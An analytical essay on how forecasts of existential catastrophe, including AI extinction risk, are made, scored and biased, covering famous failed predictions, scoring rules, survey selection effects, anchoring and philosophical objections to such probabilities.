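The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but famine deaths over the decade numbered in the millions. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests across much of Asia.

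Ehrlich had written that mass starvation would happen whatever emergency programmes governments began, so his forecast was wrong even if the warning encouraged people to act, as his defenders can argue. A forecast of mass starvation unless farming improved would have been much harder to refute.

In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich paid. But Ehrlich would have won the same bet in many other ten-year periods, so Simon's win is weak evidence about whether resources were running out.

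### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 Martin Rees predicted on the website Long Bets that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, accepted the bet in 2017 for $400. Pinker argued that very few people want to cause senseless destruction, and even fewer also have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021), Rees replies that rare extreme events dominate the total risk, so years of progress can be misleading.

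The bet does not show what probability Rees had in mind. Long Bets requires even odds, as Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, and the winnings go to charity. Someone who thought the chance was 20% might still have accepted those terms to draw attention to the danger.

Covid killed 1.8 million people in 2020, and a commentator in The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) declared Rees the winner. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts believed it had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker agreed to wait for better evidence.

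In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a new test, under which Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men* that the original bet had been too vague to settle, so they had borrowed the criterion from a Metaculus forecasting question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim…*. The median probability given by 579 forecasters on that question was 2%.

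Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, checked the 11 agencies in December 2024 and found that none had made such a statement. He expected Pinker to win, but for the wrong reason, because agencies can stay silent whatever the truth is. Pinker also expected to win, though he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 60%.

Later findings have not ended the dispute. In January 2025 the CIA, which was not among the 11 agencies, judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence (Klepper 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). That June a World Health Organization group said that most scientific data pointed to an animal origin, but that it could not get the data it needed to assess a laboratory accident, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025). A forecaster who had given Rees's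 event a 20% chance should get a Brier score of 0.64 if the virus escaped from a laboratory and 0.04 if it did not. Forecasts of catastrophes "caused by AI" could also be hard to score if the cause is disputed.

### Forecasts that were too low

In early 1914 the British journalist H. N. Brailsford wrote that he believed the six great powers would fight no more wars with one another. Five of them were at war by the first week of August. Mistaken forecasts of safety like this one are less familiar than false alarms like Ehrlich's, partly because people who expect no disaster seldom publish a dated forecast.

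Past forecasts underestimated pandemics. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people by 2100, or about 1% a year. But three influenza pandemics had each killed about a million people or more in the twentieth century, a rate of about 3% a year, which gives a 94% chance by 2100. Britain's 2017 register of national risks rated pandemic influenza as a grave danger, but estimated that an outbreak of a new infectious disease would kill up to about 100 people in the country.

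Superforecasters also underestimated Covid after it had begun. On 20 February 2020, they gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later, and it did. One such miss does not prove poor calibration. But the question was already urgent because cases were growing exponentially, and a government that relied on the forecast would have lost a month of preparation.

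A collection of failed predictions can be misleading. Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and ten of them happen. Their calibration is perfect, but a critic could cite only the 90 false alarms and an admirer only the ten successes. The Lugar survey is more useful than a list of famous predictions because it recorded every answer before anyone knew the outcome.

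### Warnings that may have worked

Pinker counts the Y2K bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates, among the false predictions of doom. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing it before January 2000, so the lack of disaster does not by itself show that the warnings were wrong. Better evidence comes from several countries that spent little and started late, and still had few serious failures. This suggests that the worst warnings were exaggerated, though these countries may have benefited from software that others had fixed.

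No such comparison exists for nuclear terrorism. By 2005, a programme Lugar helped create had worked with Russia to deactivate 6,624 warheads, had helped remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and was paying for better security at weapons sites. Allison's estimate assumed that governments would stay on their current path, but they did more in the following years to secure nuclear material. His forecast could therefore have been right about what would have happened if they had not.

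A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving two probabilities in advance, such as 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they adopt a stated set of safeguards. If governments adopt the safeguards, researchers can score the 5% forecast but not the 30% forecast, which they would need to check to judge whether the safeguards were worth the money.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

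A long period without a catastrophe is better evidence than a single decade without one. The table compares four possible annual risks of nuclear war between nuclear powers. It assumes that the risk stayed constant and that someone considered all four equally likely in 1945.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without war | Probability of this risk after 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 42% |
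| 0.1% | 92% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which here means dividing each chance in the middle column by the sum of all four. The 5% estimate now has a probability close to zero, while the two lowest estimates are still almost equally probable. The average annual risk, weighted by these probabilities, falls from 1.5% to 0.26%, and most of that comes from the 19% probability that the risk is 1% a year.

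It would take centuries to distinguish between the lower estimates. The record would favour an annual probability of 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one after about 330 years without nuclear war, and 0.01% over 0.1% by the same margin after about 3,300. Even supporters of the anthropic shadow argument can accept most of this arithmetic, since people would probably have survived many such wars.

Much less time has passed since forecasts of existential catastrophe appeared. In 2003, Rees gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century. If the danger is spread evenly up to 2100, his estimate implied an 85% chance that civilisation would survive until now. Someone who thought the danger negligible would have put that chance at 100%, so survival so far favours their view over Rees's by less than 1.2 to 1.

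### Why scores barely separate small probabilities

A wrong forecast raises the average Brier score by the square of its distance from the true probability. For a true chance of 0.1% and a forecast of 1%, the increase is:

(0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008

The forecast is ten times too high, but its scoring penalty is no larger than that of a 50.9% forecast for a fair coin. The tenfold error could matter far more to a planner deciding how much to spend on prevention.

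Even asking many questions may not show who forecasts rare events best. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 unrelated events, each with a true chance of 1%. One person always says 0%, another 0.1% and the third 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the person who said 0% gets the best score and the person who was right gets the worst. If just one event happens, the order reverses.

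A logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are again better.

| True chance | Forecast | Average extra Brier score | Average extra logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

The Brier score gives the same trivial penalty to a tenfold underestimate of a rare event's probability as to a tenfold overestimate. The logarithmic score penalises the underestimate twice as heavily as the overestimate, and gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that happened. But it can't show whose forecasts were too low until a few of the events have occurred.

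### Accuracy over long horizons

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes about 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics, which he began collecting in the 1980s. On average, the experts did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

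Some things change slowly enough to be predicted further ahead. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders, even over shorter periods. Accuracy also fell faster on borders. Long-range forecasting can therefore sometimes work, but the nuclear forecasts covered a small number of countries whose programmes experts could watch for years, and experts have had no comparable series of civilisations approaching extinction to observe.

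For advanced AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that too few forecasts have resolved to measure calibration, but revisions give an early indication of how stable the forecasts are. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys was a good reason to revise, but a 48-year change in a single year shows that the forecast for full automation was imprecise.

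## Who produces the estimates, and how that biases them

Nobody can score most forecasts of existential catastrophe, so readers often judge them by who made them. But a group's median estimate depends partly on how its members came to join, even if they all answer honestly.

### The Harvard talk

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI. Kestin and Soares compared the answers the audience gave before the talk with those of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

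| | AI researchers | Harvard audience |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | March 2026 |
| Invited | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | Anyone who wanted to come |
| Answered | 15% of those contacted | 89 people, before and after the talk |
| Assumption about AI companies | None | They proceed "largely unimpeded" |
| Form of answer | Any number | One of seven ranges |
| Median for extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% | 40–60% |

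The assumption about companies could make an honest answer much higher. Someone who thinks the overall risk is 20%, but 50% if nobody restrains the companies, should answer 50%.

Another question at the talk gives clearer evidence of self-selection, because pollsters had used the same wording before. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI improved a lot in the meantime, and few of the audience were undergraduates, but the 53-point gap with the Harvard students still suggests that the talk's title mostly attracted people who were already worried. Those who had heard little about the subject gave estimates about as high as those who had heard a great deal, so the worried people had not necessarily studied it.

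After an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the median estimate rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their answers rose from 17% to 28%. Kestin had put counterarguments to Soares on stage, but some people may still have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous.

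### People who study existential risk

Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely has little reason to make a career of preventing it. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports a 2021 survey sent directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. The 44 people who answered gave a median probability of 30% that AI systems would make the future drastically worse by not doing what people intended.

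Studying a danger can also give people good reasons to fear it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that, in the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. Even this difference could be due to selection, because worried people may think about the subject more. It is also much smaller than the difference between AI researchers and the summit's attendees, so it does not justify attributing most of that larger gap to study alone.

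The same selection can raise estimates for other hazards. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the rest, so experts in a field that recruits people worried about AI will probably also give high estimates for nuclear war. About 44% of the tournament's experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

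The organisers said that their experts might not be representative. One reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that experts who spend months debating existential risk with strangers may be unusually open to strange ideas, whereas superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby. The reader proposed testing this by measuring participants' personalities, or by recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison.

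### People who answer surveys

AI Impacts emailed its 2023 survey to about 18,500 working addresses, and 85% of the recipients did not take part. Grace and colleagues compared public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also under-represented. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The respondents had less-cited work and were more often academics.

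These imbalances probably matter little, because academics and people in industry both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave 10%, and people in Asia were slightly less likely to reply, which would make the overall figure too low. A bigger problem is that nobody can look up what non-respondents think about the risk. If a share *o* of respondents are worried, and worried people are *k* times as likely to reply as others, the share of all researchers who are worried is:

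*o* / (*o* + *k*(1 − *o*))

On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If researchers who would answer this way were three times as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up only 23% of all researchers. On the question about long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If researchers with that view were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, the median for all researchers would be below 5%.

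AI Impacts has good evidence against one version of this worry, that people concerned about AI risk were more likely to answer its survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so AI safety enthusiasts cannot be responsible for that figure.

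This does not rule out bias from sceptics who refuse to take part. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers on when human-level AI would arrive, one told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined its survey to say why. Only 12 gave a reason, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

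### People who publish a number

Compilations of public estimates omit people who never gave one. Shendruk lists five well-known estimates of p(doom). Four are 10% or higher, and for the fifth, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says only that it is above zero. Sceptics often refuse to give a number or offer only a comparison, as LeCun did. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, but he was reviewing Carlsmith's report and had to give a figure.

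Suppose 20 researchers think the risk is 20% and 80 think it is 0.1%. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second publish their estimates, readers will see ten estimates of 20% and four of 0.1%. The published median is 20%, while the median of all 100 researchers is 0.1%. A survey that reached everyone would correct this in a way that collecting more published figures would not.

### Shared circles and familiar numbers

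Many of the best-known estimates come from people who worked together. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Ord, Sandberg, Millett and Snyder-Beattie also worked. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also paid for the eight-week study of AI sceptics and, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

People who read the same papers and discuss them with the same colleagues may make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging their estimates is only as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

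*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Number of forecasters | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

If the errors of the 2,778 respondents to the AI survey had a correlation of just 0.1, their forecasts together would be about as informative as those of ten independent forecasters. Nobody can measure this correlation for extinction forecasts, because that would require knowing the forecasters' errors.

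A well-known estimate can also influence people who have never met, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose five people privately put the risk from AI at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 20%, then read Ord's estimate of 10% and move halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale. Their new estimates are 1%, 2.2%, 3.2%, 5.5% and 14%. The median has tripled, and the highest estimate is now 14 times the lowest instead of 200 times, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Ord's figure would lower the estimates of people who start above 10%.

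The evidence that people anchor on Ord's estimate in particular is indirect. Participants in the 2022 tournament read earlier expert estimates in their background material, and some experts cited Ord's during the discussions. Hinton says he lowers his public figure because others disagree. They may all have had good reasons to learn from other people, but a reader who counts their estimates as independent evidence will be too confident.

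### Reasons to sound alarmed

Shendruk argues that when AI insiders warn of extinction, somebody is probably benefiting from the hype. A warning can make a company's product seem more powerful and draw attention away from harms it is already causing. Campaigners and researchers can also benefit, because a frightening estimate can bring them donors, readers and jobs.

AI companies, however, also have an incentive to play down the risk. The same warning could lead to restrictions or frighten away customers, and employees who own shares could lose money. An incentive to exaggerate is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show what the speaker believes. Anonymous answers are better evidence of what people believe, and in the 2023 survey, which promised anonymity, people in industry were no more worried than academics. But the survey covered researchers who publish papers, so it is poor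 evidence of what chief executives believe.

AI Impacts also denies that it has a reason to please its funders. It says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. That is a reasonable defence of the survey's methods, but funders can affect which estimates exist, without changing anyone's answers, by paying for studies of the risks that already worry them.

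### Reasons to sound calm

Experts can also harm their reputations by taking extreme events seriously, as the infectious-disease specialists whom Manheim interviewed feared. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that research on catastrophic risks from AI often meets with scepticism, even from experts. Calling the risk negligible is also safer for a person's reputation than predicting a catastrophe within ten years, because the person appears to be right every year until a catastrophe happens, whereas a failed prediction may make them look foolish.

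Superforecasters earned their title in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), they are about 1.5% of 14,300 volunteers, and tournament questions are much tidier than real problems. People who expect little change will often score well in tournaments where most things stay the same. Expecting little change probably contributed to the superforecasters' low estimates for AI progress, though it also helped them on climate technology. Whether it makes their extinction estimates too low depends on whether AI will break with past patterns, which the two sides dispute.

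People who build a technology may underestimate its dangers, partly because those who consider it dangerous choose other work. The space shuttle is a well-documented example. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 1 in a million.

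AI researchers may be similarly optimistic. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones. In a separate question, 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. They may be right, since they know the technology better than most, but technical knowledge does not always make people calmer. The NASA engineers also knew their technology well and were far more worried than their managers.

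### Scope neglect and conjunction

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a list of cognitive biases that might distort judgements of global risks. One is scope neglect, in which people respond too little to the size of a disaster. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. In a later study, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Both figures come to about 0.05% a year, although the first death toll is 80 times the second. Scope neglect could explain the match, but the two groups of forecasters were different, and forecasters may also expect the danger to grow after 2045. If scope neglect is the cause, the estimate for the larger disaster is too high, the estimate for the smaller one is too low, or both.

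Another bias on the list is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland. In 1983 the two psychologists also found it in estimates of a natural disaster. They asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

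### What better sampling would cost

Random sampling prevents researchers from choosing people they know, but the people sampled may not respond. Only 6.2% of the randomly chosen AI researchers who received a neutrally worded invitation took part in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), researchers approached random people in person at AI conferences and got complete answers from 40.4% of those who gave an email address, a rate that excludes anyone who refused to give one.

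Researchers can follow up with a sample of the people who did not reply. Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 of them and got three answers, too few to show much. AI Impacts suggests paying some people far more than its usual $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. It spent roughly $100,000 on payments in 2023, which would be enough to offer $250 each to 800 randomly chosen people if half of them replied. The share missing would then fall from 85% to 50%. With 400 replies, the margin of error on a share near 50% would be about five percentage points, compared with three for the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question, but the higher response rate is probably worth the loss of precision.

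A cheaper method is to give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) estimated each person's chance of responding from their field, publications, citations, career length and previous work with AI, then weighted the answers to match everyone contacted. This works only if people with the same recorded traits have similar opinions whether or not they reply. Even among researchers with identical careers, fear of extinction could affect who takes part.

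To limit anchoring, researchers can ask participants for an estimate before showing them anyone else's, as Aird did with his blank spreadsheet, and then ask again afterwards. The first estimates will be less informed, but the change between the two shows how much other people's estimates influenced them. This takes more of the participants' time and is hard to do with experts who already know Ord's table.

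Disclosing interests takes almost no effort. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), for example, states that the Future of Life Institute supported and was a partner in its survey of national security professionals. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Readers who know this can check the questions and the choice of respondents more carefully, though they still have to guess whether the partnership affected the answers.

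## Whether the numbers mean anything

Even a perfectly representative panel with no conflicts of interest would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Some critics think any such estimate is worthless. Others object only to precise figures based on little evidence, or to governments acting on them.

### No past cases, no theory, no track record

Extinction can happen only once, so on the frequentist account Ord's 1 in 6 has no meaning. Some hazards do have a usable record. A 2022 calculation based on impacts on the Moon, for example, put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), by a data scientist, makes the milder objection that nobody can check the calibration for most of Ord's other hazards, and suggests reading the figures as a ranking.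 But a funder cannot learn from a ranking whether AI is twice or a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war.

Taken strictly, the frequentist objection rules out too much, including weather forecasts. Tomorrow is also unique, but forecasters estimate its chance of rain from earlier days they judge to be similar. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree and instead ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic that a particular figure is right.

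| What the forecaster offers | Where it works | Why it fails for AI, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Car insurance, where the choice of data might change an estimate by 20% | Animal extinctions and deadly accidents are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it |
| A theory | Asteroids, where physics links the energy of an impact to the damage | Estimates of the computing power a human-level AI needs do not cover loss of control |
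| A track record | Elections | Skill at predicting elections is no reason to believe a forecast of an alien landing |

Track records are also a poor way to detect exaggerated small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never forecasts below 1%, and calculate that detecting the exaggeration with a logarithmic score would take about a hundred million forecasts. If this forecaster and an accurate one answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but nobody has made close to that many.

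Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting extinction as research, but they do object to governments using the results, because they think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids a company to release its model openly owes the company an explanation, and a forecaster's unexplained 3% doesn't provide one. After four months of debate in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates still ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

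This is a strong argument against basing a costly restriction on a single figure, but a weaker one against restrictions in general. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that prediction has no reference class either. One reader of their essay replied that if the uncertainty is so deep, governments should look for policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that superforecasters deserve more weight than AI experts, but in the tournament's first 38 results the two groups were about equally accurate, and the experts did better on the AI questions.

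### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow, because knowing it would mean having already discovered it. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new discoveries. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses this argument against forecasts of humanity's long-term future.

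In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch says that someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900 could not have included nuclear power. Even a forecaster who somehow knew about it might not have foreseen the environmental movement against it, and so might have concluded that carbon dioxide would stop building up by the middle of the century. When Walker asked whether people should use estimates like Ord's to set priorities, Deutsch answered, "Basically, absolutely not." He made an exception for cases such as asteroids from the asteroid belt, where the probability comes from a good explanation.

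Deutsch also applies the argument to probabilities. Zender's *The Unknowable Future* quotes him as writing that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" that depends on new knowledge. This is the weakest step, because forecasters can leave room for discoveries they cannot name, as Ord does with his row for unforeseen hazards. A person in 1900 could not have described a nuclear reactor, but could sensibly have thought it likely that the new century would bring an important new source of energy. The argument also has no natural time limit. A discovery next month could affect an election next year, yet people forecast elections with some success.

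Masrani replies that some long-range forecasts rest on laws, which always hold, while others rest on trends, which can stop. Astronomers can use physical laws to predict the return of Halley's Comet in 2061, but a child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second will not keep growing at that pace. This is a good reason to distrust a date for superintelligent AI that comes from extending a trend line. But climate forecasts, which Masrani counts as resting on laws, also need assumptions about future emissions, and those depend on politics and inventions. Climate scientists therefore publish separate forecasts for different levels of emissions. Popper explicitly allowed predictions of this kind, which say what will happen under stated conditions.

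Deutsch has also argued that attempts to forecast the unknowable are biased towards bad outcomes. A plausible reason is that people can already see the problems but not the future solutions. In the comments on *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a reader replied that anyone who knows an estimate is too pessimistic can get a better probability by lowering it until they can no longer tell which way it is wrong.

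### False precision and lost attention

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that the number is persuasive because of the expert's reputation, with no method behind it. Combining many such numbers only produces another baseless number. Narayanan and Kapoor say the meaning is lost twice, first when an expert turns a vague fear into a number and again when an official turns the number back into a vague feeling. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and considered this optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call a figure optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

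Even an accurate estimate can leave out something important. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about strategists at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford also worries that talk of human extinction from AI draws attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Shendruk is concerned about the harm AI is already doing, and cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including one in which a self-driving car hit a child.

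Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* that a small and unrepresentative field should not decide which risks humanity takes. Better forecasts would not answer this political objection, because people who agree on a probability can still disagree about what risk is acceptable and who has the right to accept it.

Replacing the numbers with words would not solve these problems. In a 1951 report, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the phrase without realizing that they disagreed about the odds. Critics who think extinction gets too much attention compared with fraud or car accidents also need some idea of how likely extinction is.

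In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that numbers make forecasters accountable and can be used alongside written scenarios. Accountability is a good reason to use numbers when forecasting next year's AI progress, but a weak one when forecasting extinction. For extinction forecasts, the main advantage of numbers over words is that readers can see how much two people disagree.

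### Following a number to its source

*Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad 2023) examines the arguments in *The Precipice* for Ord's pandemic estimates of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. For natural pandemics, Ord argues from the fossil record that the risk of extinction is very low and concludes that most of the remaining risk comes from permanent collapse. Thorstad finds that Ord gives no argument for how likely that collapse is.

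For engineered pandemics, Ord describes laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme, the falling cost of biotechnology and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas. Thorstad replies that sceptics accept most of these facts, and that the facts do not show how anyone could make a pathogen capable of ending humanity. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists, but Thorstad quotes an expert who judged that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. A thousand-page report for the American government on gain-of-function research modelled at most 80 million deaths.

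Ord's estimate for climate change, 1 in 1,000, also looks high beside more detailed work. John Halstead's book-length report puts the indirect existential risk at about 1 in 100,000, according to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*. But a detailed estimate isn't necessarily accurate. In *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a climate scientist points out that economic models that leave out war and mass migration cannot estimate the chance that either would cause a collapse, but adds that this is no reason to think the chance is high.

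Even if there is no good argument for 1 in 30, it doesn't follow that the true figure is 1 in a million. Thorstad thinks claims of extinction should start from a very low probability and need strong evidence to raise it, but that starting point is also a degree of belief. Thorstad also doubts that 10,000 repeats of Covid would include one existential catastrophe. A reader objected that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier. Another reader noted that nobody could yet have evidence about what amateur biologists will be able to do in 2085. Thorstad's criticism is still a good reason not to treat 1 in 30 as established or cite it without its supporting arguments.

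### What a degree of belief commits someone to

The usual defence of such numbers is that people's choices reveal their degrees of belief. If someone can take either side of a bet on a claim, they will switch sides at some odds, and those odds reveal the probability they give the claim. Their probabilities also have to be coherent, because incoherent ones can lead them to accept a guaranteed loss. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance and no catastrophe a 95% chance should be willing to pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if catastrophe happens and 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.05 and always pay exactly $1.

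Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but a different choice can measure a person's probability of extinction. Suppose a machine would remove all risk of extinction from pandemics this century but had a known chance of causing extinction itself. Most people would refuse to switch it on if that chance were 1 in 2 and would agree if it were 1 in a trillion. The chance at which a person is equally willing to switch it on or leave it off is their probability of extinction from a pandemic this century. Many people could not name an exact chance and might hesitate anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

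Coherence is a weak test, because a person who puts the risk at 0.0001% and one who puts it at 90% can both pass. It also doesn't settle whether people must reason with probabilities. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani considers the objection that every decision implicitly assigns values, and answers that decision theory describes neither how people decide nor how an ideal reasoner should. In *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Freitas-Groff (2020) shares Masrani's worry about utopian thinking but defends expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

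Defenders of numerical estimates are right that refusing to give a number does not avoid the decision. A government that rejects a $10 billion safeguard has acted as if the benefit were worth less than that. But its choice shows only an upper limit on how much it values the safeguard, and it may have had other reasons for rejecting it, such as protecting civil liberties.

None of these objections applies to every estimate. Shendruk's and Thorstad's apply to unsupported figures, and Popper's applies to confident predictions that ignore future discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor's applies most widely, because nobody can show that any estimate of the probability of extinction from AI or engineered pandemics is calibrated. A person can use such an estimate to express a belief and guide their own choices, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree.

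### When precision matters

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction from some hazard this century by a tenth. The table compares two possible prices for the measure, counting only the 8 billion people alive today.

| Risk without the measure | Expected deaths avoided | Cost per life at $10 billion | Cost per life at $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800,000 | $12,500 | $12.5 million |
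| 1% | 8 million | $1,250 | $1.25 million |
| 10% | 80 million | $125 | $125,000 |

A government willing to spend $1 million to save a life should buy the $10 billion measure in every row. The risk at which a measure breaks even is:

cost / (0.1 × 8 billion × value of a life)

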